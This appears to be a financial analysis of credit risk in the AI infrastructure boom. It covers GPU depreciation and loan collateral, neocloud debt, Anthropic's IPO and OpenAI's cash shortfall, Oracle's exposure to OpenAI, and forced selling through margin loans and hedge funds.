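The big technology companies now support a great deal of other companies' debt. Seven of them, including Nvidia and Oracle, have more than $1 trillion of leases that have not started yet and more than $2 trillion of purchase commitments and guarantees, by the Fed's count. The ECB counts more than $4 trillion of commitments outside the companies' balance sheets, according to Lichtenberg's *European Central Bank sees 'historical parallels with the dotcom and subprime bubbles'* (2026). These are maximum amounts payable over many years,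 so they are not comparable with debts, and many of the payments will buy buildings and chips the companies want. Like Nvidia's promise to CoreWeave, these commitments protect lenders better against one borrower's failure than against a general fall in demand for AI.

Schmedders argues that if a big customer merely cut its spending plans, without defaulting, investors might mark down its suppliers' shares, its project vehicles' bonds and private loans to other data centres together, and lenders might refuse to finance new projects. Existing leases would still be binding, so many of these markdowns would not lead to missed payments. A pension fund or a listed BDC could wait for markets to recover, but a bond fund facing withdrawals or a developer whose construction loan was about to fall due could not.

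Investors could sell less selectively if they can't see what a fund holds. Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, warned in November that opacity can worsen sell-offs because "it is hard to know where risk resides." BDCs report their holdings loan by loan every quarter, so a worried investor can check whether one has lent to a particular company. An investor in a less open fund may be unable to check, and may ask for their money back as a precaution.

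## What would lenders recover if AI borrowers defaulted?

If a single AI borrower defaulted today, a lender with a claim on its chips would probably get most of its money back, because computing power is scarce and other companies would rent the chips. If demand for AI fell and many borrowers defaulted together, the chips would lose value just when lenders needed to sell them. Lenders with no claim on particular assets would do badly in both cases.

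### The parts of a data centre

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* puts the typical cost of an AI data centre at $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, including $30 billion for computing equipment. The table's power and cooling shares come from the broker Bernstein, as reported in *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost*. The last row's share is the remainder, so it is very rough. The first three lifetimes come from a French public supercomputer described in *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (2026).

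| Part | Share of cost | Useful life |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and other computing equipment | about 68% | 5–6 years of heavy use |
| Generators, transformers and backup power | about 15% | 25 years |
| Cooling | about 4% | 20 years |
| Land, building and other costs | about 13% | Decades for the building; no limit for the land |

The table has no row for the right to draw electricity from the grid because it costs little compared with the equipment. But a new site can wait years for a connection, so a buyer may want a bankrupt data centre mainly for its grid connection. Feeley (2026), in *Are the Neoclouds Done?*, expects most of the recoverable value to be in powered sites and grid rights, and little in the chips.

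Different lenders have claims on different parts of a data center. Outside lenders to hyperscalers' projects mostly finance buildings and power equipment, and Meta also guarantees a minimum value for Hyperion. Lenders to neoclouds mostly finance chips. Neoclouds often rent their buildings, so these lenders may have no claim on the site or its grid connection.

Buildings can also go out of date. A Chinese news article by 董, *顶尖风投a16z：顶尖人才涌向AI基建*, quotes Ben Horowitz of the venture capital firm a16z, who expects the next generation of chips to make most existing data centres obsolete. Server racks used to draw 5 to 10 kilowatts each and are moving towards 100 to 150, which requires liquid cooling and stronger floors. Horowitz was promoting a fund that invests in replacements, but lenders with loans against older buildings should still worry.

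### How fast chips lose value

*DumpsterCluster* (Cao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a working AI cluster built from second-hand parts and gives resale prices for Nvidia's chips. The A100, which cost $12,000 at launch in 2020, sold for $1,900 in March 2026, an average loss of about 27% a year. The V100, which cost $10,000 at launch in 2018, sold for $60, an average loss of 48% a year. The newer H100 cost about $32,000 in 2024 and $18,500 second-hand in March 2026, which works out at a loss of roughly 24% a year.

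Chips lost value faster as they aged. But Cao and colleagues have no prices for the A100 and V100 in their first three to four years, when big data centres were still using them. Lenders have the most at stake in those years.

H100 rents fell steeply and then rose again. An H100 rented for more than $8 an hour in the summer of 2023 and $3.60 in early 2025, according to Zeoli's *How Long Does a GPU Last?* (2026). One-year contracts, which are usually cheaper, fell to a low of $1.70 in October 2025 and were back at $2.35 by March 2026, when providers had sold out of capacity for immediate use. In mid-October, the H100 rented for $2.74 in transactions, while providers advertised a median of $3.53 (EconoTimes, *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour*, 2026). Its rent was still rising in late November, after the sell-off in AI shares (EconoTimes, *B200 Implied GPU Rental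 Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%*, 2026).

Even the A100 still earns money. It rents for $1.02 to $1.58 an hour, down from $4.10 in 2020, but costs about $0.40 an hour to run. In August CoreWeave signed an A100 contract that lasts until 2029. Free-to-download AI models may be one reason for the demand. Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* argues that these models can keep older chips useful, though Ornn sells data on chip prices and so has an interest in an active chip market.

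### Three years or six?

Large owners of AI chips typically spread the cost over five or six years in their accounts, but sceptics think three would be more realistic. In Epoch AI's model of a one-gigawatt data centre, the annual cost is about $13 billion if the computing equipment lasts three years and $7 billion if it lasts seven.

Owners have good evidence that chips physically last. Google's cloud business retired its last P100 chips after nine years, and Microsoft's retired the V100 after eight. *Nobody knows what a used GPU cluster is worth* (McNulty, 2026) cites a failure rate of 9% a year, derived from a Meta report. Zeoli replies that Meta was counting interruptions, most of which a restart can fix. At one US research centre, staff had to replace six of 1,056 chips, less than 1% a year.

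The case for a three-year life is that older chips must compete with better ones. Cao and colleagues found that older chips use much more energy for the same work, so they are cheaper overall only where electricity is cheap. Chips also earn more when they are new. Zeoli estimates that an H100 bought for $40,000 in late 2023, including its share of the server and network, would earn about $101,000 after running costs in six years, half of it in the first two. An owner that charges the same depreciation every year therefore reports too much profit at first and too little later. While companies keep buying more chips each year, most of their chips are new, so their profits look better than they will when growth slows.

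Resale prices in March 2026 fit the six-year depreciation schedule better. If depreciation is the same each year, a two-year-old chip is worth 67% of its cost on a six-year schedule and 33% on a three-year one. The H100 sold for about 58%. The A100, at almost six years old, sold for 16%, which is more than its value on either schedule. But chip rents had just risen by 38% in five months, so these prices are a poor guide to what chips would sell for in a glut.

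### A five-year loan against chips

Suppose a borrower buys chips for 100 with a loan of 80, and repays 16 at the end of each year. The table shows what happens if the chips lose 20% or 40% of their remaining value each year.

| End of year | Loan outstanding | Chips losing 20% a year | Chips losing 40% a year | Shortfall at 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 1 | 64 | 80 | 60 | 4 |
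| 2 | 48 | 64 | 36 | 12 |
| 3 | 32 | 51.2 | 21.6 | 10.4 |
| 4 | 16 | 41 | 13 | 3 |
| 5 | 0 | 32.8 | 7.8 | 0 |

If the chips lose 20% of their value each year, they always cover the loan. If they lose 40% each year, the loan exceeds their value at the end of each of the first four years. In that case, the lender would recover the least if the borrower defaulted at the end of year three. It would get back about 68% of the loan, still far more than the 16% that telecom bondholders recovered.

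The chips' market value covers the loan at every year-end if it falls by less than about 31% a year. The A100 and H100 lost less than that on average, and the V100 lost much more. Even at the slower rate of loss, a lender that got only half the market price in a forced sale would be short by 24 after the first year, 16 after the second and 6.4 after the third.

### Why the customer's contract matters more

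A lender loses nothing while the borrower keeps paying, even if the loan exceeds the value of its collateral, so the contract to rent out the chips is usually worth more to lenders than the chips. *The Second Contract* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) examines the credit agreements of CoreWeave and two other neoclouds, IREN and Nscale. The agreements bar the companies from selling their servers in the ordinary course of business and limit their borrowing based on contracted revenue and coverage ratios.

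In March 2026 CoreWeave borrowed $8.5 billion against equipment and a customer contract. According to Latham & Watkins (2026), the law firm that advised CoreWeave, this was the first loan of its kind with an investment-grade rating. Friedman argues in *CoreWeave Issued Yet More Debt* that rating agencies look first at whether the customer can pay and only then at how fast the chips will age.

This works until the customer contract ends. Zeoli believes borrowers normally repay chip loans by then, but *The Contracts Run Three Years. CoreWeave's Newest Debt Runs Five* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) describes an exception, a five-year, $2.6 billion loan that CoreWeave took out in August 2026. The customer contracts behind that loan average three years, so under the repayment schedule in the table, 40% of the debt would remain when the average contract ended.

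Zeoli's figures for the H100 can be used to estimate the rent its owner would need to repay a loan. Suppose the owner had borrowed $32,000 of the $40,000 for five years at 10% interest. In the third year, the owner would owe $6,400 of principal and $1,920 of interest. With the chip rented out 70% of the time, covering those payments and the running costs would take about $1.76 an hour. At the October 2025 low of $1.70, the coverage ratio would have been 0.96, so the rent would not quite have been enough. At $2.74, the ratio would be about 1.7.

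After a default, lenders may prefer to keep the chips running. The lenders behind a $5 billion debt deal for Elon Musk's AI company xAI can take over its cluster of 200,000 chips near Memphis and rent it out until the debt is repaid. McNulty doubts this would be easy, because the cluster's value depends on engineers who know how to keep it working and could leave. The lenders could hire another operator, but they would probably lose some income during the handover.

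Unsecured lenders are in a much weaker position. In 2025 S&P Global Ratings expected holders of CoreWeave's unsecured notes to recover about 25% in a default, roughly the average recovery on US junk bonds in 2001 and 2002. *Fitch awards first-time ’BB-’ rating to CoreWeave, $1.5 billion senior notes included* (2025) reports a recovery rating of RR4, which on Fitch's scale means an expected recovery of 31% to 50%.

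An AI developer that rents all its computing power has few chips to seize, and its trained models lose market share quickly. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) studied a marketplace where customers can easily switch models. A leading model's share of revenue halved within twelve weeks and fell by 96% in a year. Its revenue held up much better because the market was growing fast. But a bankrupt developer that could not afford to train new models would soon have little to sell.

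### Why durable fibre was poor security

Fibre-optic cable lasts for decades, yet in 2002 one carrier's rights to use fibre sold for less than 1% of their original price. Lenders need a buyer soon after a default, so an asset's long life raises what they recover only if the buyer will pay for the later years. If a cable will earn nothing for ten years and then be worth 100, a buyer who wants a 15% annual return will pay about 25 today, even if the cable needs no upkeep. In 2002 there was also the risk that the cable would not be needed in ten years, which nobody could rule out.

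The fibre's durability also made the glut last longer. AI chips age much faster. If companies stopped buying chips and retired their existing ones after six years, half of an evenly aged stock would be gone in three years. The smaller supply would help owners of the newer chips, but a lender with a claim on the older ones might still lose money.

AI lenders have one clear advantage over telecom lenders because customers are already waiting. Martin Casado of a16z says the fibre of the 1990s was speculative, whereas almost all of today's AI chips have buyers before they are made. The firm expects new data centres to need about 44 gigawatts of extra power by 2028, but the grid to add only about 25. If so, a site with a working grid connection should find a buyer even if its owner fails.

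A power shortage helps a lender less if its only security is old chips. In late November Nvidia's newer B200 rented for $9.52 an hour, about three and a half times the H100's October rent, but it uses less than twice as much electricity. An owner with limited power therefore has a reason to replace old chips with new ones. More efficient chips could eventually ease the power shortage, just as better equipment multiplied the capacity of fibre. Sites would keep their scarcity value only if demand for computing grew faster than chips improved.

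### If many borrowers defaulted together

When one neocloud fails because of bad management, its rivals can take over its chips and customers. But when several fail because rents have collapsed, those rivals are short of money too. Hyperscalers could afford to buy the chips, but they might have spare chips of their own. Shleifer and Vishny described the same shortage of natural buyers for airlines.

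Cheap sales would also hurt borrowers that had not yet defaulted, as they did in telecom. An owner is better off renting out an H100 for anything above its $0.40 running cost than switching it off. The indebted owner in the earlier example needs $1.76, but a company that bought the same chip cheaply from a bankrupt neocloud could profit at $1. Long contracts would delay the damage, since customers would still owe the agreed rent.

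### Gartner's forecast of write-downs

The research firm Gartner (2026) estimated in October that over $3.5 trillion of spending on AI infrastructure will be at risk of impairment by the end of 2030. A company records an impairment, or write-down, when an asset is worth less than its accounts show. Gartner reasons that data centre owners would need $8.5 trillion of revenue through 2030 to cover their announced spending and financing costs and earn a 12% return, but it expects no more than $3.6 trillion (Gibson, 2026, *$3,5trn of AI infrastructure spend risks being exposed to impairment*).

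The forecast assumes that companies keep spending at their present pace, which would total $7.5 trillion between 2025 and 2030, and that most AI revenue goes to companies that sell software and services. Hong (2026), in *The AI boom is nearly $5 trillion short of paying for itself*, puts the data centres' share of that revenue at 30% at most. If the $3.6 trillion is 30% of all AI revenue, data centre owners would have to collect about 70% of all AI revenue to close the gap.

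Gartner's test is strict, because spending approaches $2 trillion in 2030 alone and chips bought that year could not pay for themselves by December. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) is far more optimistic, estimating that a data centre could pay for itself in about a year at the rents then charged for immediate use. That is probably too optimistic, because large customers usually pay less and chips are not in use all the time.

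A write-down is also a poor measure of what lenders would lose. A data centre that earned a 5% return would fail Gartner's test but might still repay its debt, and shareholders absorb losses before lenders do. Gartner expects more than 80% of neoclouds to stop operating independently by 2030. Lenders could lose a great deal on those that go bankrupt, but they may be safer than before when a stronger company buys a neocloud and takes on its debts.

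## What would follow if a leading AI company could not sell its shares?

A leading AI company that failed to sell its shares could probably pay its bills from cash for a year or more. After that, it would have to buy less computing power, and its most indebted landlords and cloud suppliers might miss debt payments. Anthropic has already sold its shares, for a record sum in a falling market. The bigger risk is OpenAI, which loses far more money and has put off its listing until at least 2027.

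### From unsold shares to missed debt payments

A listing matters to lenders mainly because it raises cash for payments the company has already promised. AI developers sign contracts for computing power years ahead, often before they have the income to pay for it. If a share sale fails, banks rarely end up with the unsold shares, because they normally commit to buying shares only after investors have placed orders.

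A hypothetical developer has promised to pay $60 billion a year for computing power. It has revenue of $30 billion a year, $40 billion in cash and, for simplicity, no other costs. It falls short by $30 billion a year, so without a listing its cash lasts 16 months.

The developer can make its cash last longer by buying less. If it can cut its purchases by 25%, its bill falls to $45 billion, its shortfall halves, and its cash lasts 32 months. But its suppliers lose that income. Suppose one of them is a data centre landlord that has a coverage ratio of 1.3 and gets 40% of its income from this developer.

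| Cut in the developer's payments | Landlord's income | Coverage ratio if running costs fall with income | Coverage ratio if running costs stay the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 1.30 | 1.30 |
| 25% | 90 | 1.17 | 1.10 |
| 50% | 80 | 1.04 | 0.90 |
| 100% | 60 | 0.78 | 0.50 |

The last column assumes running costs of 35 and debt payments of 50. A real landlord would probably fall between the two columns, because it would save the electricity an absent tenant would have used but still pay for staff, insurance and repairs. It can pay its lenders until the developer cuts by about 58% if its costs fall with its income, or by about 38% if its costs are fixed.

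A landlord whose coverage ratio falls below 1 can delay default if it has a reserve to draw on. Lenders to such projects often require one, commonly equal to about six months of debt payments. At a ratio of 0.78, the landlord is short by 22% of each payment, so a six-month reserve lasts about 27 months. At 0.50, it lasts a year. The landlord can use that time to look for another tenant.

Refinancing could fail much sooner. A landlord whose construction loan falls due next spring needs a new lender by then, and lenders will know about the failed listing. They may refuse to lend even though the AI developer is still paying its rent in full.

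The result depends more on revenue than on the listing. If the developer's revenue doubled in the second year, its cash would never run out. If its revenue halved at the start, the cash would last less than 11 months. Investors are most likely to refuse the shares when growth disappoints, so a failed listing and weak revenue would probably happen together.

### Anthropic's listing

*Anthropic, OpenAI IPO paths diverge as firms sound alarm bells for civilization* (Randall, 2026) reported that in September Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, was considering raising up to $100 billion at a valuation of around $2 trillion. By 10 November it was planning to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each. Eight days later it priced 980 million shares at $83 each, according to *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (Oreskovic, 2026).

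Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, opening at $111.50 and closing at $97.17 (ABC News, 2026, *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*). Five days later they fell to $82.78, just under the offer price (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic shares fall below their $83 IPO price for the first time*). By 1 December they had passed $110.

Pejic (2026), in *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race*, attributes the recovery to Anthropic's entry into a large share index and to news about its models' results in cryptography. Index funds buy whatever joins their index, and one firm estimated that they could buy up to 30% of the shares in the offering. The recovery is therefore only weak evidence that investors had become more confident about AI.

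Published valuations differ because the price changed and because there are two ways to count the shares. Singh's *Is Anthropic Worth $1 Trillion—or $1.3 Trillion?* uses the amended prospectus of 10 November. Anthropic expected to have about 13.09 billion shares outstanding after the sale, which would be worth $916 billion to $1.02 trillion at $70 to $78 each. Including staff options and other securities that could become shares raises the value to about $1.3 trillion at the middle of that range. At $83, Anthropic was worth about $1.1 trillion without those securities and roughly $1.5 trillion with them.

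The amounts raised also differ according to what they include. The table follows the final totals from Anthropic (2026).

| Amount ($ billion) | What it includes |
|---|---|
| 81.3 | The 980 million shares in the original offering |
| 93.5 | The same, plus 147 million extra shares that the banks had an option to buy |
| 107 | The original offering plus a $26.0 billion private sale to seven companies |
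| 119.5 | The offering, the extra shares and the private sale |
| 117.6 | Anthropic's own part of that total, before fees |

The remaining $2 billion or so went to existing shareholders who sold some of their own shares.

The offering valued Anthropic at a quarter less than the $2 trillion discussed in September, but its price was above the published range, so whether it fell short depends on which plan is used. Orange's 2001 offering, by contrast, was priced below its first range. The lower valuation also did not reduce the cash Anthropic raised. At $2 trillion, its owners would have given up 5% of the company to raise $100 billion. They gave up about 8% and raised more.

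When the shares dipped below $83, the listing briefly met the mildest definition of failure. Anyone who had bought at the opening price had lost 26%, but Anthropic kept the money it had raised. An earlier fall might have cost it a little. Banks usually sell extra shares at the start, then either buy them from the company or, if the price has dropped, buy them back in the market. Anthropic's banks had bought all the extra shares from it by 20 November. If the price had fallen below $83 on the first day, they might have bought in the market instead, and Anthropic would have received up to $12.2 billion less.

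Elon Musk's rocket and AI company SpaceX had a similar experience. It listed in June at a valuation of $1.77 trillion and raised $75 billion, or $85.7 billion including the extra shares. It was worth $2.1 trillion at the end of its first day, fell below its offer price after about a month, and was back at about $1.95 trillion on the day Anthropic listed. Neither fall stopped Anthropic from selling its shares.

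Stan (2026), in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, noted that the main US share indexes were at seven-month lows that day. A well-regarded AI company could evidently still raise a huge sum in a bad market. This is weaker evidence that a weaker company could do the same, since it would also be seeking money from investors who had just bought $119.5 billion of Anthropic's shares.

### If Anthropic's sale had failed

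Anthropic would not have run out of money soon. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the October prospectus as showing that the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion. It had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of the year. Most of its reported net loss of $104 billion for the first nine months came from the accounting for its convertible notes, which investors can exchange for shares. As the shares became more valuable, so did the notes, and Anthropic had to record the increase as a loss, although it paid out no cash.

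Anthropic came close to breaking even in the third quarter, with an operating loss of $567 million on revenue of $17.0 billion (Rijo 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Its expenses included $2.0 billion of non-cash charges and $5.0 billion for computing power on short contracts, which cost more than buying power years ahead but are easier to drop.

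The long contracts are much larger. By 10 November Anthropic had promised to pay about $900.9 billion over as long as twenty years, nearly all of it for computing and infrastructure. That averages $45 billion a year over the full twenty years, but the early years may well cost more. If Anthropic had to pay $90 billion a year while its revenue stayed at the third quarter's pace of $68 billion a year, the $131 billion would cover the gap for almost six years, leaving out salaries and other costs. If its revenue halved, the money would last a little over two years.

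Anthropic's revenue could fall quickly. About 80% of it comes from businesses that pay for what they use, and many contracts let customers cut back or leave with little or no notice (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). Anthropic owes much of its computing bill whether or not anyone uses the computing power. In June its customers were bound by contract to only about $10.8 billion of future purchases. Anthropic told investors that it "must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments. A drop in usage would have threatened lenders more than a failed share sale.

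Most of Anthropic's cloud commitments are to strong suppliers that have other income. In October it had at least $475 billion of commitments, of which at least $389.9 billion was with Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and SpaceX's AI business. The remaining contracts include some with neoclouds such as Nscale and Lambda, which would find it harder to replace a large customer.

Some suppliers could lose income quickly. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, describes a contract under which Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, but either side can cancel on 90 days' notice. SpaceX could therefore lose $15 billion of yearly income within three months. By contrast, the data centre company TeraWulf has leased about 401 megawatts at a Kentucky campus to Anthropic for twenty years. The building will open in stages in 2027 and 2028, so TeraWulf's lenders depend on Anthropic's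 finances well into the 2040s.

### OpenAI's cash and commitments

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, filed confidentially for a stock market listing in June. In September its chief executive, Sam Altman, called a listing at that point "ill-advised" and postponed it until at least 2027. This is a mild form of failed listing, because OpenAI had never announced a date or a price.

OpenAI has a much larger shortfall to cover than Anthropic. In 2025 it spent $34 billion and had revenue of $13 billion, according to the Financial Times figures in Stan (2026), *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO*. In the third quarter of 2026 it had revenue of $10 billion and an operating loss of $13.5 billion. Excluding staff pay in shares and other items, the loss was $10.9 billion, up from $10.1 billion in the previous quarter (Landymore, 2026, *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*).

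OpenAI's revenue then stopped growing, according to press reports collected in Radar Digital's *OpenAI expects to burn US$ 45 billion in cash in 2026* (2026). At the end of November it was running at about $50 billion a year, the same as in September and almost 20% below the company's internal forecast for the quarter. OpenAI expects to use up $45 billion of cash in 2026, up from the $25 billion it expected in February. People familiar with the company partly blame weak sales of its newest model, GPT-6.2.

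OpenAI replies that its advertising business is growing fast and that it sees new sales in cybersecurity. Advertising brings in about $3 billion a year at the current pace, according to *오픈AI, 11월 기준 연환산 매출 내부 목표보다 20% 낮아* (박, 2026). That is 6% of OpenAI's revenue, so advertising would have to grow enormously to close the gap with the company's internal revenue target. But two flat months after a quarter of 50% growth are weak evidence of a lasting slowdown.

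OpenAI had more than $130 billion at the end of September and has promised to pay an estimated $750 billion for computing power through 2030. How long the cash would last without a listing depends mostly on when those payments fall due:

- At this year's rate of $45 billion, it would last almost three years.
- If OpenAI paid the $750 billion evenly from 2027 to 2030, it would owe about $188 billion a year. With revenue stuck at $50 billion, the cash would last about 11 months.
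- With the same payments and the $105 billion of revenue that OpenAI has projected for 2027, it would last about 19 months.

The second and third estimates are probably too pessimistic about 2027, even though they leave out all other costs. Suppliers are still building many data centres, so OpenAI's payments are likely to start low and rise as the sites open. The difficulty would then come in 2028 or later, when OpenAI will need either far more revenue or a new source of money.

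A successful listing would not solve this. If investors valued OpenAI at the same multiple of third-quarter revenue as Anthropic at $83 a share, OpenAI would be worth about $880 billion. Selling 8% of the company, as Anthropic did, would raise about $70 billion, enough to cover the gap in the second estimate for another six months.

Pejic argues that OpenAI is in a "down-round trap". A down round is a sale of shares at a lower valuation than the last one. In Pejic's view, Anthropic's moderate debut gave investors a sober benchmark, so OpenAI would have to list well below the $1.25 trillion valuation it now wants from private investors. It would then raise less cash and hurt its reputation. The benchmark has since moved, and at Anthropic's price of $110 on 1 December, the same multiple values OpenAI at about $1.15 trillion. OpenAI's losses are now a bigger obstacle than Anthropic's share price.

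### Oracle's reliance on OpenAI

Oracle, a database company that now also builds data centres, would be one of the first to suffer if OpenAI cut its spending. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI misses internal revenue targets at $50bn annualised* (2026) names OpenAI as a major customer of both Oracle and Nvidia. In September 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had agreed to buy about $300 billion of computing power from Oracle over roughly five years, starting in 2027. The terms may have changed since, but the reported deal averaged $60 billion a year, more than Oracle's total revenue of $57 billion in its 2025 financial year. The deal also made up about two thirds of the future revenue that Oracle had under contract at the time.

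Oracle has to spend much of the money before OpenAI pays. It buys the chips and signs long leases on buildings, which the landlords finance with debt. If OpenAI stopped paying, Oracle would still owe the rent. The landlords' lenders would be safe as long as Oracle could pay, so the loss would fall first on Oracle's shareholders and then threaten its bondholders.

Insuring Oracle's debt against default costs about 3% a year. If bondholders would lose 60% in a default, a common assumption in this market, that price suggests a default risk of about 5% a year. The true risk is probably lower, because sellers of this insurance also charge extra for having to pay out in bad times. Even without a default, a cut in OpenAI's payments could lower Oracle's rating by two steps to junk and force some investors to sell.

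Unlike a neocloud, Oracle has an old and profitable software business to fall back on, just as the parent companies in the telecom listings had their phone customers. It could also rent the computing power to someone else, and might lose little while computing power is scarce. But $60 billion a year is nearly as much as Anthropic's entire revenue at the current pace, and few other customers could take on even half of it.

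### Where else the money could come from

Private investors have recently supplied sums as large as any listing. OpenAI raised $122 billion from them in March at a valuation of $852 billion, and Anthropic raised $65 billion in May. But by the autumn OpenAI had cut the target for its new round from $30 billion to $20 billion and its proposed valuation from $1.4 trillion to $1.25 trillion, and it was still struggling to close the deal. Altman maintained in November that demand for AI shares far exceeded supply.

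Both can be true if investors want the shares but at a lower price. OpenAI could then raise the money by accepting a lower valuation. To raise $100 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, it would have to sell 8% of the company. At half that valuation, it would have to sell 16%. Existing shareholders and staff would dislike that, but landlords and lenders would be better protected. A private round would fail as a substitute for a listing only if investors refused to buy at any price because they doubted the company would survive. OpenAI is not yet in that position.

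Suppliers have already invested in Anthropic, but they could stop when it most needed the money. The seven buyers in its private sale were AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC, all of which sell chips or computing power, or make chips for others. They put in 22% of the $119.5 billion. Amazon apparently has another $15 billion to invest in Anthropic under an existing agreement, according to *Anthropic IPO Preview*. Amazon raised the recorded value of its Anthropic shares by $50.5 billion in one quarter. If Anthropic's valuation collapsed, Amazon would have to reverse some of that paper gain while deciding whether to invest more, although the write-down would cost it no cash.

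Borrowing has worked mainly where a stronger company guaranteed the debt. For example, a separate vehicle bought Google's chips and leases them to Anthropic. It owes about $35 billion, according to Cape Fear Advisors, and Broadcom guarantees $29 billion (83%) of that. For the guaranteed portion, the lenders are relying largely on Broadcom, which is also Anthropic's supplier and shareholder.

A developer without such a guarantor would pay much more to borrow. At the 15% yield on CoreWeave's unsecured bonds, $100 billion of debt would cost $15 billion a year in interest, or 43% of the revenue OpenAI expects for 2026. France Télécom made up for Orange's weak listing with bonds, but it had revenue from millions of phone customers to cover the interest. When a company already spends more than it earns, debt is the worst substitute for a share sale for the financial system, because it puts lenders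 at risk instead of shareholders.

Renegotiating contracts costs the developer the least. The developer can ask to delay deliveries, take less power or pay over a longer period. A supplier with a waiting list may be happy to agree and rent the power to someone else at a higher price, but one without a waiting list has to choose between accepting a smaller payment and risking none. Either way, reducing the developer's payments lowers somebody else's income. The landlord in the example can survive a 25% cut in income but not the loss of all of it.

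US bankruptcy law gives the developer bargaining power over its landlords. A bankrupt tenant can reject a lease, and the landlord's claim for future rent is capped at the larger of one year's rent and 15% of the remaining lease, up to three years' rent. With twenty years left at 1 billion a year, a landlord could claim about 3 billion of the 20 billion owed. If unsecured creditors recovered 25%, the landlord would receive about 750 million, plus whatever a new tenant paid. It therefore has good reason to accept a large rent cut. The cap applies to property leases, so a cloud company that sells computing power as a service could claim more, though it would still be an unsecured creditor.

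Developers can also cut the computing power they use for research. In the first half of 2026 Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for developing future models and $2.4 billion on serving customers. A developer that stopped training new models could in principle give up most of its computing power and keep its current income for a while. But it would still owe the payments it had promised, and its customers would soon leave for better models.

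A takeover by a richer company would help lenders most, because the buyer would normally inherit the contracts, but very few companies are large enough. On the day Anthropic listed, Apple was worth $5.1 trillion, Microsoft $3.8 trillion and Nvidia $3.6 trillion. If OpenAI's price had fallen to $500 billion, Microsoft could buy it with new shares worth about 13% of Microsoft's value. But Microsoft would also take on up to $750 billion of computing payments, so it would probably insist on smaller contracts first or wait to buy the models and hire the staff out of bankruptcy. Competition authorities might also object, since the most likely buyers are OpenAI's suppliers and rivals.

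## Would a fall in AI shares force investors to sell other assets?

A fall in AI shares would force some investors who had borrowed against them to sell other assets, but the sell-off that began in June 2026 has forced few visible sales. By mid-November the companies supplying the AI boom had lost $4.2 trillion of market value, according to Schmedders, yet other shares held up fairly well and weak companies outside AI could still borrow. As of 5 December 2026, the sell-off was not a systemic deleveraging, but it was a mild test because the S&P 500 had fallen by only about 5%. A much larger fall would also make households spend less, which could push companies unconnected with AI into default a year or two later.

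### Loans from brokers

FINRA, which oversees US brokers, publishes a monthly total of margin loans, which investors take out to buy shares. The total was $1.06 trillion in August 2025 (FINRA, *Margin Statistics*). It peaked at $1.5 trillion in June 2026 and fell to $1.48 trillion in September (EconoTimes, *U.S. Margin Debt Growth Slows to 31.4% but Stays Near Record*, 2026). *Wall Street is loaded up on margin debt* (Mark, 2026) gives $1.448 trillion for October.

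US rules generally let an investor borrow up to half the price of a share. After that, the investor's equity, which is the value of the shares minus the loan, must stay at or above 25% of the shares' value, and many brokers require more. If an investor borrows 50 to buy shares for 100, a broker that applies the 25% rule will demand cash when the shares fall below 66.7, and one that requires 30% will do so below 71.4. Nvidia lost over 30% of its market value in the six weeks after its record on 6 October, according to *The AI bubble is cracking. Wall Street is nervous* (Minevich, 2026). An investor who had bought only Nvidia shares at the peak, with the largest possible loan, would therefore have faced a demand for cash from a broker that requires 30%.

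If the shares fall to 60, the investor has 10 left, or 17% of the account. To get back to 25%, the investor can either sell 20 of the shares and repay the broker, or pay in 5 of cash. The investor can raise that cash by selling 5 of something outside the account, such as a bond fund. An investor who expects AI shares to recover will prefer to sell the bond fund, which spreads the selling to an unrelated market.

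Margin loans equalled only 1.13% of the value of US shares in 2025, according to the data site Wealth in America, so borrowers could repay them all by selling about 1% of all shares. Those sales could still move prices a lot if they happened within a few days. Brokers are fairly safe, since one that has lent $50 against shares worth $100 loses money only if the price falls by more than half before it can sell.

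Margin lending showed little sign of forced selling by October 2026. Margin loans had fallen by only 3.5% since June, and some borrowers probably repaid by choice. By comparison, they fell by 9% between January and April 2025, when new US tariffs frightened investors. But the October total does not cover the worst week for shares, which came in early November, and FINRA would normally publish November's total in the third week of December. The totals also leave out bank loans and bets made through derivatives. Continuum Economics' *Margin Call* treats margin debt as a useful measure of how vulnerable the market is, but a poor guide to when it will fall.

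### Hedge funds

Hedge funds invest for wealthy clients and institutions, and can borrow much more than a broker's ordinary customers. A fund with capital of 20 and debt of 80 might own 40 of AI shares and 60 of other assets. If the AI shares fall by 20%, the fund loses 8 and its leverage rises from 5 to 7.7. To bring leverage back to 5, it has to sell assets worth 32 and repay debt. Its remaining AI shares are also worth 32, so if it wants to keep any of them, it must sell other assets.

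Funds that need cash quickly tend to sell whatever is easiest to sell, which can include government bonds. In March 2020, hedge funds that had borrowed to buy US government bonds sold large amounts of them. For several days bond prices fell along with share prices, until the Federal Reserve bought huge amounts of bonds.

Shares in the neocloud CoreWeave fell by about 15.5% on 14 October 2026. The yield on ten-year US government bonds had jumped above 5.30% that morning after a bad inflation report. It then fell back as nervous investors moved money into government bonds, according to *AI tremors felt in corporate bond market* (Phillips and Peck, 2026). If hedge funds had been rushing to sell assets for cash, yields would more likely have kept rising. One day is weak evidence, however, given how highly leveraged US hedge funds now are.

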